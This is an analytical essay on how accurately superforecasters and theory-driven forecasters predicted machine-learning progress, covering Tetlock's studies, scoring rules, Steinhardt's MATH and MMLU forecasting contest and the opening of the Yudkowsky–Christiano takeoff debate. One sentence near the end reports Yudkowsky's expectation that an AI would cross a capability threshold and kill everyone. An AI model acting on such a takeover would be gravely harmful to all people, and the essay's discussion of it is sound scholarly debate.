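# Superforecasters and worldview-based predictions of machine-learning progress: their records and how much to defer to each

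## Two ways to forecast AI, and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) come mainly from two kinds of people. Superforecasters are generalists who earned high accuracy scores in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, and who reason from trends and from how often similar things have happened. Others make worldview-based predictions, which start from a theory of how machine learning works, what makes systems more capable and where its development leads. Some of these forecasters expect very fast progress, while others expect current methods to stall.

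The two groups often disagree, and a reader who cannot check their reasoning has to decide how much to defer to each. Suppose the question is whether any AI system will reach a given score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) before the end of next year. A superforecaster who has never trained a model says 5%. A researcher with a detailed account of why systems will soon reach that score says 25%. The superforecaster's record comes from forecasting wars, elections and bond yields, while the researcher knows the subject but her predictions may never have been scored. Whom to believe depends partly on what the superforecaster's record measures and partly on how much we can learn about either forecaster from a few outcomes.

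### Where superforecasters come from

The idea grew out of research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who from 1987 to 2003 asked experts for the probabilities of political events up to five years ahead, such as whether apartheid would end without violence. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts had trouble beating chance or simple statistical rules. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, points out that extrapolating each case's own trend was more accurate than any of the human forecasters, and that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

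Among these generally weak forecasters, Tetlock found that accuracy varied with thinking style. Hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it to every new subject, scored lowest, while foxes, who combine many small ideas and distrust grand schemes, scored highest. This is probably the best-known reason for doubting worldview-based forecasts, since a hedgehog is more or less a person with a worldview. But Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, had forecasters in a later tournament rate themselves on a single fox-to-hedgehog scale and found that the answers did not significantly predict accuracy. One crude self-rating measures thinking style less well than Tetlock's questionnaire, so this result fails to confirm his finding but does not refute it. Tetlock also thinks hedgehogs are useful because they do the deep thinking that produces detailed causal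 models, which foxes can then weigh against each other.

The later tournament ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, gave five university teams hundreds of questions, such as whether Moody's would downgrade Greek sovereign debt between 3 October and 30 November 2011. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, advise anyone repeating this process to start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve (reach a known answer) within six to nine months, and then pick the top 2%.

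The top forecasters mostly stayed accurate the following year, which would be unlikely if they had stood out among thousands of entrants only by luck. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the project's own account of its strategy, reports that the elite teams kept their accuracy two years in a row. Kokotajlo cites two figures from Tetlock's later book, *Superforecasting*. The correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their status. Mellers and colleagues also identified the best 100 and worst 100 of their 743 forecasters after only 25 questions had closed, and the gap between the groups lasted through the rest of the 199 questions.

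Studies of AI also use the label "superforecaster". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) applies it to anyone who reached the top 2% in a year of the IARPA tournament, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Most of the superforecasters in this 2025 survey about AI qualified through the tournament, so they earned the label on questions that IARPA asked between 2011 and 2015.

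They work in a fairly definite order, which Kokotajlo summarises from Tetlock's book. They break the question into parts and start with the outside view, which means finding a reference class (a set of past cases similar to this one) and calculating how often the outcome occurred in it (the base rate). They then take the inside view, cautiously adjusting the base rate for the particular causes at work in this case. Next they look for other people's estimates, repeat the process while it still helps, and combine the results. As news arrives, they update the forecast, usually in small steps. For the Greek question, a forecaster might start with how often agencies downgrade a country in a debt crisis within any two months, then adjust for the state of the bailout talks that autumn.

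There is some evidence that taking the outside view improves accuracy. When trained forecasters labelled their explanations with the principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes was associated with better accuracy. Kokotajlo reasonably cautions that questions with an obvious comparison class may simply be easier.

### How strong the evidence is

Superforecasters clearly beat other volunteers. Over the four years of the tournament, they were more accurate 300 days ahead than regular forecasters were at 100 days. It is much less clear that they beat experts, though people often state it as fact. *Book Review* (2016), a widely read Slate Star Codex post on *Superforecasting*, repeated the usual claim that superforecasters did 30% better than CIA analysts who had classified information.

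*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by the research consultancy Arb, traced this number to a leak reported in a 2013 newspaper column, and found that later writers had supported it with an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues. That paper compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where analysts traded contracts whose prices served as probabilities. The project's best combined forecast had an error score of 0.15, about 35% lower than the analysts' 0.23.

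But the two figures were calculated differently. The project gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then pushed the result towards 0 or 1, while the analysts' figure was the price in a thinly traded market. When Arb compared the project's own prediction market with the analysts' market, the two performed about equally well, and the plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023), written by Arb's founders a year later, put the like-for-like advantage at about 10%, which was not statistically significant.

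The study also had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that now sells superforecasts, has acknowledged that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. The comparison may not have tested expertise either. Christian Ruhl, replying to Arb, observed that an analyst in that market might have been a specialist on the Horn of Africa forecasting the price of the rouble.

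Tetlock's earlier book does not fill this gap, because its "dilettantes", who did about as well as the area experts, were people with doctorates forecasting outside their own speciality. Arb found only one study comparing a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It was unpublished, and the forecasters did about 3% better. The Institute for Progress essay describes a similar project on 217 infectious-disease questions, in which experts with forecasting experience did best. Individual cases are mixed. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, beat a panel of experts on American COVID-19 numbers, but they took until mid-February 2022 to give a Russian invasion of Ukraine more than a 50% chance, weeks after US intelligence had begun warning of it.

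Arb guessed, with only 40% confidence, that machine learning may be complex enough to reward expertise, in which case the people to look for are competent practitioners who enjoy forecasting. Superforecasters therefore have a proven skill at estimating short-run probabilities, but no proven edge on AI questions over someone who knows the field and has practised forecasting.

### Predictions from a worldview

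The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who had launched a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks in 2021, contrasted two ways of anticipating future AI systems in a series of blog posts that began in January 2022 with *More is different for AI*. The Engineering approach, which most machine-learning researchers favour, extends measured trends. The Philosophy approach reasons about what very advanced systems would be like, often through thought experiments about things no current system could do. Steinhardt was writing about safety, and he said the two approaches make "wildly different predictions" about the main risks and what to do about them. Engineers tend to find the philosophers ungrounded, and the philosophers tend to think most engineering work is irrelevant.

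Steinhardt started from the Engineering approach but argued that it misses emergence, a change in kind that results from a change in amount alone. A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it, packed densely, produces a nuclear reaction. One of his examples from machine learning is a network that fits its training examples perfectly after 1,000 steps but still fails on new ones, then masters those too at some point before a million steps. Extrapolating the early part of that curve would not have predicted the later improvement. Steinhardt counted four such breaks from trend in the history of AI, around 1995, around 2015, in 2020 and in 2021. He concluded that pure extrapolation undermines itself, because the breaks are becoming more frequent and extrapolating that trend means expecting other trends to break.

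The count is rough, and Steinhardt conceded that his choice of examples probably favours recent ones. A reader of *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, the post that made this case, raised a better objection, that all the evidence for sudden changes came from engineering and none of it showed a philosopher predicting one in advance. Steinhardt replied that he did not think either approach was inferior, but that machine learning by default uses perhaps 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and he would move closer to half and half. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), he added thought experiments to the two things people usually compare future AI with, current AI systems and humans.

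The exchange shows the weak point of worldview-based prediction, which is that a forecaster can know that trends break without knowing which one will break, when, or in which direction. A theory deserves credit as a forecasting tool only if forecasters use it to assign an event a higher probability than a rival theory implies, and do so before the outcome is known.

### Where the two overlap

Superforecasters and theorists both use data and ideas, and their methods can overlap. Steinhardt's Engineering approach is itself a worldview, and it recommends trend extrapolation. The Good Judgment Project also trained volunteers to extrapolate over time when a quantity was continuous, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023). A superforecaster and an enthusiast for scaling up AI models may extend the same curve and get the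 same number.

Forecasters may also extend the same trend differently, depending on their theories of how AI works. For example, the best scores on a hypothetical benchmark in five successive years might be 10, 12, 14, 16 and 28. The average gain over the whole period is 4.5 points a year, which puts next year's score at 32.5. The latest gain is 12 points, which puts it at 40. The data alone don't determine which period to use. Someone who thinks last year's jump came from a one-off trick will use the whole period, and someone who thinks it came from a new training method that can still produce large gains will use only the latest year.

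The same difficulty is worse with reference classes. Mellers and colleagues call them "elusive" even in geopolitics, where a forecaster can at least compare the Syrian civil war with earlier civil wars. For the long-run effects of AI, one person's reference class is general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took decades to spread, and another's is the appearance of a new intelligent species, which has happened roughly once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent theorist of AI risk whom Kokotajlo quotes, calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side insists that its own comparison is the outside view. He proposes thinking about the causal process and asking which similarities matter. That is inside-view reasoning, so the outside view cannot settle such disputes.

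Despite this overlap, the distinction still matters. Theory has little effect on forecasts of next year's score on an old benchmark with a long, smooth history, because nearly everyone will extrapolate from similar stretches of past data. But forecasts about the first arrival of something unprecedented depend mostly on the forecaster's theory.

### Person, method and aggregate

A claim such as "superforecasters expected slow progress" can refer to people, a way of reasoning, or a number that a researcher computed from many answers. Evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

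The 30% claim made this mistake by crediting individuals with the accuracy of a combined forecast. A good aggregate can be more accurate than nearly everyone in it. According to figures Kokotajlo takes from Tetlock, the control group was beaten in the tournament's second year by 78% by the project's official forecast and by a little over 60% by its best individual, Doug Lorch. An aggregate can also take a value that nobody holds. The project's formulas gave extra weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then "extremized" the result, so that a weighted mean of 70% might become 90%. The reasoning is that if many people reach 70% from different evidence, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them had. Extremizing was unnecessary for teams of superforecasters, who had already shared what they knew.

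The method is also distinct from the person using it. A theorist can start from base rates, and a superforecaster can rely on a hunch about AI. About an hour of training in the method improved ordinary volunteers' accuracy by 6% to 11%, a useful gain but far too small to make them superforecasters. The forecaster can now also be an AI system. In September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, one won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, though its human competitors did not necessarily include the world's best forecasters.

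When a group's median forecast on AI turns out badly, the members may have lacked knowledge or chosen a poor reference class, or the median may have hidden a minority who were right.

### Scoring a forecast

A prediction can't be scored unless it includes a number. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) notes that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that forecasters whose predictions appear wrong tend to argue that the event almost occurred or will occur later. Worldviews presented as essays are especially open to this vagueness and these excuses.

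The Brier score is the usual measure of how accurate a probability forecast was. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the probability given to "yes", and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The original Brier score is 2(p − y)². It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. Many writers leave out the factor of 2, which halves every score, so readers need to know which version was used to interpret a score. In the IARPA tournament, where some questions had more than two possible answers, giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.53, and the average participant scored 0.30.

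The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is zero for a perfect forecast and more negative for worse ones. Like the Brier score, it is "strictly proper", which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating her real belief. The two rules differ at extreme probabilities. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get almost the same Brier score (1.9602 and 1.9996), while the logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2, and a forecast of exactly zero scores minus infinity. The choice of rule can therefore decide which forecaster looks better on claims about very unlikely catastrophes.

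Here are the two forecasters from the beginning, with the original Brier score and natural logarithms.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.805 | −3.00 | 0.005 | −0.05 |
| 25% | 1.125 | −1.39 | 0.125 | −0.29 |

If AI beats the benchmark, the researcher who said 25% does 0.68 points better on the Brier score than the superforecaster who said 5%, even though both thought it unlikely. If it doesn't, the superforecaster does 0.12 points better. Over a long series of such questions, forecasts of 5% do better than forecasts of 25% on the Brier score if fewer than 15% of the events happen, and on the logarithmic score if fewer than about 13% do.

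A score of this kind reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of all the events to which someone gives 70%, about 70% should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give high probabilities to events that will happen and low ones to events that will not. In Kokotajlo's example, a person who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time has a Brier score of 0.32, while one who always says 93% and is right 93% of the time has 0.13. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second discriminates much better. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so raw scores from different studies are not comparable. Because people choose which questions to answer, tournament researchers usually standardise, measuring each person's score on a question against the average and spread of everyone else's on the same question.

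If the benchmark falls, that one outcome cannot show that the researcher understands AI and the superforecaster does not. A forecaster who correctly gives a 5% chance to each of twenty independent events has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them happen, and people will remember that one. It would also be a mistake to conclude that the superforecaster understands AI better if the benchmark doesn't fall. Even if the true chance was 25%, as the researcher said, the superforecaster would get the better score three times out of four.

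The difference between two forecasts' logarithmic scores shows how far one result should move a reader, because it is the logarithm of the odds by which the outcome favours one forecast over the other. Suppose a superforecaster gives an event a 5% chance and another forecaster gives it 25%. If the event happens, the result favours the 25% forecast by 5 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours the 5% forecast by only about 1.27 to 1, so it takes seven such results to offset one event that happens. A reader who began at 10 to 1 in favour of the superforecaster's figure should still favour it by 2 to 1 after the event happens.

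More questions help if they are independent. Suppose the researcher's 25% is correct for each of twenty independent benchmarks. A superforecaster who says 5% every time then gets the better Brier score only about 9% of the time, with a further 13% chance of a tie. But AI benchmarks seldom move independently, since one new training method can raise scores on most of them within months. In the extreme case, either all twenty benchmarks are beaten or none is, and the superforecaster wins three times out of four, as with one question. The total winning margin is then twenty times as large, but it is no stronger evidence of who forecasts better.

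Real sets of questions fall between full independence and perfect correlation. If every pair of results has correlation r, a standard approximation is that n questions carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 therefore carry about as much information as two independent questions. Nobody knows the right value of r for a set of AI benchmarks, but a contest with dozens of questions about the same few companies' models, all resolved in the same year, may provide only a few independent tests of a forecaster's judgement.

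## The benchmark forecasting contest of 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a contest to test how well forecasters could predict scores on machine-learning benchmarks. It ran until the end of September on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate probabilities, typically by a proper scoring rule. For each of four benchmarks, forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score any AI system would have reached by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes, split across the four dates, with more for the later ones.

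Later writers disagree about who these forecasters were. Marginal Revolution's *AI trends relative to AI predictions* (2024) attributes the forecasts to researchers, while the blog Planned Obsolescence attributes them to superforecasters. Steinhardt has used both "professional forecasters" and "superforecasters". Hypermind recruited them, and his accounts don't mention that they were selected for past accuracy, as the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters were. The contest is therefore good evidence about generalists who forecast for money, but weaker evidence about superforecasters in the strict sense.

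The best-known of the four benchmarks is MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests. A system has to produce its own answers rather than choose from options. Computer-science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it, while the best model in 2021 scored 6.9%. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. Guessing gets 25%, and specialists answering in their own fields would get about 90%. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what happens in short video clips. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how often an image classifier is right about pictures that have been slightly altered to fool it.

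### The first results

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Progress was faster than forecast on the three capability measures and slower on the robustness measure. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because robustness matters for safety.

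The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the ranges to which the forecasters had given 90% probability. Two misses out of four would not be strong evidence against the forecasters on their own, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of four independent questions about 5% of the time. That figure rises to about 11% if misses on MATH and MMLU always occur together, which is possible because both results depend on the same language models. The size of the MATH error is much stronger evidence. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Their median for June 2025 was 52%, so nearly all the progress they expected over four years happened in the first year.

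### How Minerva reached 50%

One system, Google's Minerva, caused the error on MATH. Google published it on 30 June 2022, the day the first questions resolved, and its score of 50.3% replaced a record of about 7%. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. Even with that delay, the forecast for June 2023 would have been too low, because its median was 21%, less than half of Minerva's score.

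*Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes the changes behind the result. Google built Minerva by taking PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and training it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Google kept the formulas, which earlier collections of web text had often removed. The extra text was only about 5% as large as PaLM's original training data. Minerva also used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its intermediate steps before giving an answer.

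Google then had the model solve each problem many times and took the most common answer. This majority voting raised the score by almost 17 points, because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and few ways to get it right, so correct solutions tend to agree. Size mattered less at this scale, with the full model scoring only 7 points more than a version with 62 billion parameters.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) observed that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms and not just bigger models. This was largely right about the cause, since making the model almost nine times bigger added 7 points and a simple vote added 17. But the better methods arrived within a year and a half, and the argument gave no indication of how long they would take. Someone who took it as a reason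 to expect slow progress would have forecast badly, despite relying on a fairly good theory.

### Whether the forecasters had an excuse

Steinhardt considered several reasons why the contest might have understated good forecasters' ability. For example, Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions, so their intervals may have been narrower than their real beliefs.

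Eli Lifland, a generalist with a strong record, entered the contest and published his forecasts. His MATH forecast was narrower than the maximum width the site allowed. He would probably have put more weight on high scores with a more flexible tool, but he thought it 90% likely that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. On MMLU he did reach the limit, and he wrote in his notes at the time, "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is the standard deviation, which measures width). He gave a 40% chance that wider limits would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, and thought the same might be true of the crowd. So the interface may explain the miss on MMLU, but it doesn't explain the one on MATH.

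The prizes were also small. Steinhardt counted 60 to 70 participants, which makes the average payout about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per question. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland (2022) reports finishing 70th of 146, so the average may have been lower.

To check whether better-paid forecasters would do better, Steinhardt had spent about $2,500 on a forecast from Samotsvety, a group he chose for its good track record and its interest in AI. Samotsvety used a tool that allowed distributions of any shape, and gave about a one-in-four chance that the record on MATH would be above 50.3% in 2026. Minerva reached that score in 2022. Samotsvety gave no forecast for 2022, but it would presumably have thought 50.3% much less likely by then.

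Neither pay nor the interface can explain Samotsvety's error. But the group's forecast was not fully independent of Lifland's, because he was a member. Lifland is not officially a superforecaster, as he pointed out when Steinhardt called him one. His MATH forecast was wrong despite his good record elsewhere. On Good Judgment Open, his Brier score was 0.23, against a median of 0.301 for other forecasters, and he led the rankings on INFER, another forecasting site.

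Lifland thought he had missed easy improvements that were likely once GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had drawn so many people into the field. He also thought he had given too little weight to how often scores on new language benchmarks rise very fast. On SuperGLUE, an earlier set of language tasks, models passed human performance in about a year and a half. The AI researcher Owain Evans gave the example of LAMBADA, a word-prediction benchmark on which scores went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Evans thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, though he admitted he had the benefit of hindsight.

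If Lifland and Evans are right, the forecasters could have done better by applying an ordinary superforecasting method to a better reference class, without a theory of how language models learn mathematics. But the right class is easier to pick in hindsight. Someone in 2021 could also have used MATH's own short history as the reference class, and in that history bigger models had scored barely higher.

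The forecasters may also have misjudged investment more than AI. The blog post *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* (2024) cites the contest to argue for fast progress, and one reader objected that the 2021 forecasts may have assumed less investment than the field attracted. If so, progress per dollar could have been slower than people expected. The post's author had no data on this, and it seems nobody has checked. Such an error would still matter to a reader who wants to know when something will happen, but it would be weaker evidence that the forecasters misunderstood the technology.

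### What machine-learning researchers expected

Steinhardt thought the median machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters. No researcher seems to have published a comparable forecast in advance, so he argued from his own case. In August 2021 he had written that the forecasters' prediction of 52% on MATH by 2025 surprised him greatly, and that he wasn't sure the top of his own range would have reached 50%. He assumed that they were right and he was wrong. He believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, and some of his students thought much faster. When his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

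Only Steinhardt's own expectation was recorded before the result. The rest of the argument relies on his impression of other people, and the one anecdote could have come from an unusual pessimist. Steinhardt is still a clear example of deference. Moving towards the forecasters' number took him in the right direction, but his estimate would still have been far too low.

The contest also doesn't support theorists who expected fast progress, because none of them had entered a higher, scorable forecast for MATH.

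### A forecast built from causes

Steinhardt encouraged researchers to register predictions for the following year and published his own in July 2022. After an hour's discussion with his research group, he forecast the best scores that would be reached on MATH and MMLU by 30 June 2023. To count, a score had to appear in a paper or an official announcement from a laboratory, and the system could not have trained on the test questions. Steinhardt would settle unclear cases on MATH himself, which he called "perhaps a bit sketchy".

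For MATH, Steinhardt listed ways to improve on Minerva and estimated how many percentage points each would add. The largest gain would come from a better method than majority voting for choosing among a model's solutions. The 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva produced at least one correct solution in its first 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems, about 25 points more than its score with majority voting. A perfect selection method could therefore add up to 25 points, and Steinhardt could easily imagine a gain of 8.

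He estimated the value of better training from earlier results. In March 2022, DeepMind had published a model called Chinchilla, along with evidence that developers were training large models on too little data for their size. A model trained in Chinchilla's way was about as good as a PaLM-style model four times bigger. Making Minerva 8.7 times bigger had added 7 points, so the equivalent of a fourfold increase should add about 4.

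Together, these and the smaller items on his list made a gain of more than 14 points easy to imagine, and his median was a gain of 21 points if a large laboratory tried to improve the score. He then checked this against past progress, which he put at about 2.9 points a month. At that rate, the MATH score would have reached 85%. But scores on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a sudden jump, so he guessed that progress would be 60% as fast and arrived at 71%, the same figure he had got by adding 21 points to Minerva's score. The agreement gives the forecast only limited support, because he chose the 60% himself and could easily have chosen another figure.

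He also used a base rate to estimate the chance of no significant progress. Six language models had set broad new records since the start of 2019, about 1.7 a year, and at that rate the chance of a year with none is 18%. Allowing for work aimed specifically at mathematics, he put the chance of no significant progress on MATH at about 12%. Combining all this gave him a median of 71%, which he raised to 73% because Metaculus users had a median of 74%. Because the forecast combined a causal model, a trend, a base rate and a little deference to Metaculus users, its success can't be credited to the causal model alone.

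### What happened by June 2023

The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, from the OpenAI paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. This was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. On MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%, at his 66th percentile.

In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, his review of the results, Steinhardt (2023) asked whether he had also been right about the causes. He put the gain at 18 points, although the scores differ by 19.3, and estimated how much each cause had contributed. The table compares those estimates with what he had expected a year earlier.

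| Source of improvement on MATH | Expected in July 2022 (points) | Estimated in August 2023 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among solutions better than by majority vote | 8, possibly 25 | 0 (a gain of about 10 did not count) |
| More mathematical training text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better chain-of-thought reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| Training with the right balance of size and data | 4, if anyone did it | 4 |
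| A larger model | about 2, if anyone built it | 5 |
| More training data of all kinds | not listed | 2 |

OpenAI found a better way than voting to choose among solutions, and it added about 10 points, but the method used data that the contest's rules excluded. The gain of 8 points for chain-of-thought reasoning came from additional training, whereas Steinhardt had been thinking mostly of better ways to use a finished model. OpenAI briefly trained the model on those of its own step-by-step solutions that had reached the right answer. The paper describes this as a way to get a convenient format, but Steinhardt suspected that it also improved accuracy, because a similar technique had raised another model's score on easier mathematics problems from 74% to 82%.

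He had forgotten that newer models would train on more data as well as being larger, and that a new system can be worse than the old one in some respects. OpenAI's model was trained on less specialised mathematical text than Minerva in its final training, 1.5 billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text) against 26 billion. He rated his reasoning "good but not great", which seems fair, since his total was close partly because his errors cancelled out. The source of improvement he expected to add most added nothing to the official score, while a larger model and better chain-of-thought reasoning added more than he had expected.

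OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training data, so Steinhardt guessed the breakdown, and he reused his original 4 points for the effect of better training. The table shows that the result was compatible with his account of the causes, but it can't confirm the size of any one of them.

For MMLU he had relied more on the trend, since scores there had risen steadily. He also saw a possible gain from combining existing work. Chinchilla held the overall record of 67.5% but scored only 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Minerva scored 75.0%. Those subjects made up 19 of the 57, so a model with the strengths of both would score about 6.7 points more than the record, or 74.2%. He added expected progress to this and arrived at a median of 82%. GPT-4 later set the record through general improvements in the model, as he had predicted, without special prompting or extra training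 for the test.

In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, lower than a combination of two existing models would have scored. Steinhardt said publicly at the time that the forecast looked too low. The question stayed open for another month, and GPT-4's score still fell far outside the final distribution. On MATH, Hypermind did better than Steinhardt because its range was narrower and included the result.

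A contest participant suggested possible reasons for the miss on MMLU. The Hypermind traders seemed less informed than others, and the site displayed the current record, which may have led people without a view of their own to forecast low numbers. The participant also asked whether the 2023 figures included forecasts that nobody had updated since 2021, which would partly explain Hypermind's poor result.

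### How much the second round proves

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus first, himself a close second, the AI experts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament third, that tournament's superforecasters fourth, and Hypermind last. Both tournament groups had forecast benchmark scores for 2024 but not 2023, so he had to judge them largely against Metaculus's latest forecasts for 2024, and their places in the ranking were provisional.

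The two leaders' results are not separate successes, because Steinhardt had adjusted his MATH forecast towards Metaculus's and found that their MMLU forecasts already agreed. A comment on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* gives the Metaculus median for MMLU as 83%, while the actual result was 86.4%. Two results near the middle of a distribution are also weak evidence of calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see two independent results both fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles a quarter of the time, and many badly calibrated forecasters could see the same.

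The second round was probably easier as well. By July 2022 forecasters already knew that chain-of-thought prompting and voting worked on MATH, and they had just seen how easily they could underestimate progress. Steinhardt's success shows that a specialist who breaks a problem into causes can make a good one-year forecast in those conditions. It is no evidence that he would have foreseen Minerva with the same method in 2021, when he expected less progress than the generalists did.

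In 2022 he had thought that experts underestimated progress even more than generalist forecasters did, but by August 2023 the experts seemed to be doing better. He suspected that this was partly selection, since experts who bother to register forecasts are more likely to be right. He also thought effort mattered, because his earlier impression came from casual hallway conversations, while the experts in the tournament gave formal numbers and had a small amount of money at stake. This suggests giving more weight to an expert's considered probability than to the same person's offhand remark.

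Metaculus had a less impressive record on AI as a whole than these two questions suggest. A review published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, describes two earlier analyses of the site's AI forecasts. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions found weak, inconclusive evidence that the community had expected more progress than occurred. The other, published in March 2023, reported that the site's forecasts on some AI questions were less accurate, by Brier score, than its forecasts in general. The larger sample does not support the conclusion, drawn from MATH and MMLU alone, that forecasters always expect too little progress.

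### The rounds of 2024 and 2025

The last two rounds seem to have no published official score. The matching Metaculus question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), closed in June 2025 with 60 forecasters, and the site lists it as waiting to be resolved.

In August 2023, weeks after the second round closed, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. One of the benchmark's creators argued that such results should not count, because the human comparison scores came from people without calculators and a short program can solve many contest problems by trying every possibility. Steinhardt replied that the text of the Metaculus question did not exclude them. If the result counted, it had already passed the 83% that Metaculus users had expected for June 2024.

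Informal figures still show roughly how the forecasts turned out. Marginal Revolution put the best MATH score at 90% in June 2024. By 2025 models were scoring above 97% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset that is not strictly comparable with the full test.

| MATH score on 30 June | Hypermind median, 2021 | Metaculus median, July 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | – | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% |
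| 2024 | 31% | 83% | about 90% (informal) |
| 2025 | 52% | 88% | above 97% (informal, on the subset) |

The Hypermind forecasts of 2021 were too low at every date, by 38 to 59 points, while the Metaculus forecasts of 2022 missed by less than 10 points in either direction. The comparison favors Metaculus because its users already knew about Minerva and had less room for error. A forecaster who expected no progress could be up to 93 points too low when the record was 6.9%, but only about 50 points too low once it reached 50.3%.

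## The Yudkowsky–Christiano bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, a few months after Steinhardt's contest opened, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI system would be capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025. The IMO is the world championship for high-school students and a harder test of mathematics than MATH. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had competed in the 2008 IMO, settled on 8%.

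The bet came out of a larger argument about how AI will develop. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a central part of that argument on 22 November 2021 (MIRI, 2021).

### Two theories of progress

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano had argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world. His reason was largely economic. If a developer can raise enough money to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have profited by spending half as much on a weaker one. Developers work hard to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. He made this view testable by predicting that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

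Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about what follows from an invention having precursors. Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has them but denied that their effects are proportionate. The reaction in a nuclear pile dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, but keeps growing if it is 1.001 times the size. AlphaGo, the Go-playing system, added little to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in playing strength. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of humanity's impact. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep economic growth near its usual rate until some AI crossed a threshold and killed everyone.

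Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated how big a jump AlphaGo was, and in a conversation with Yudkowsky and Cotra he asked how it compared with the history of chess programs. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the argument back to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, who expected AI to arrive as gradually as the Industrial Revolution.

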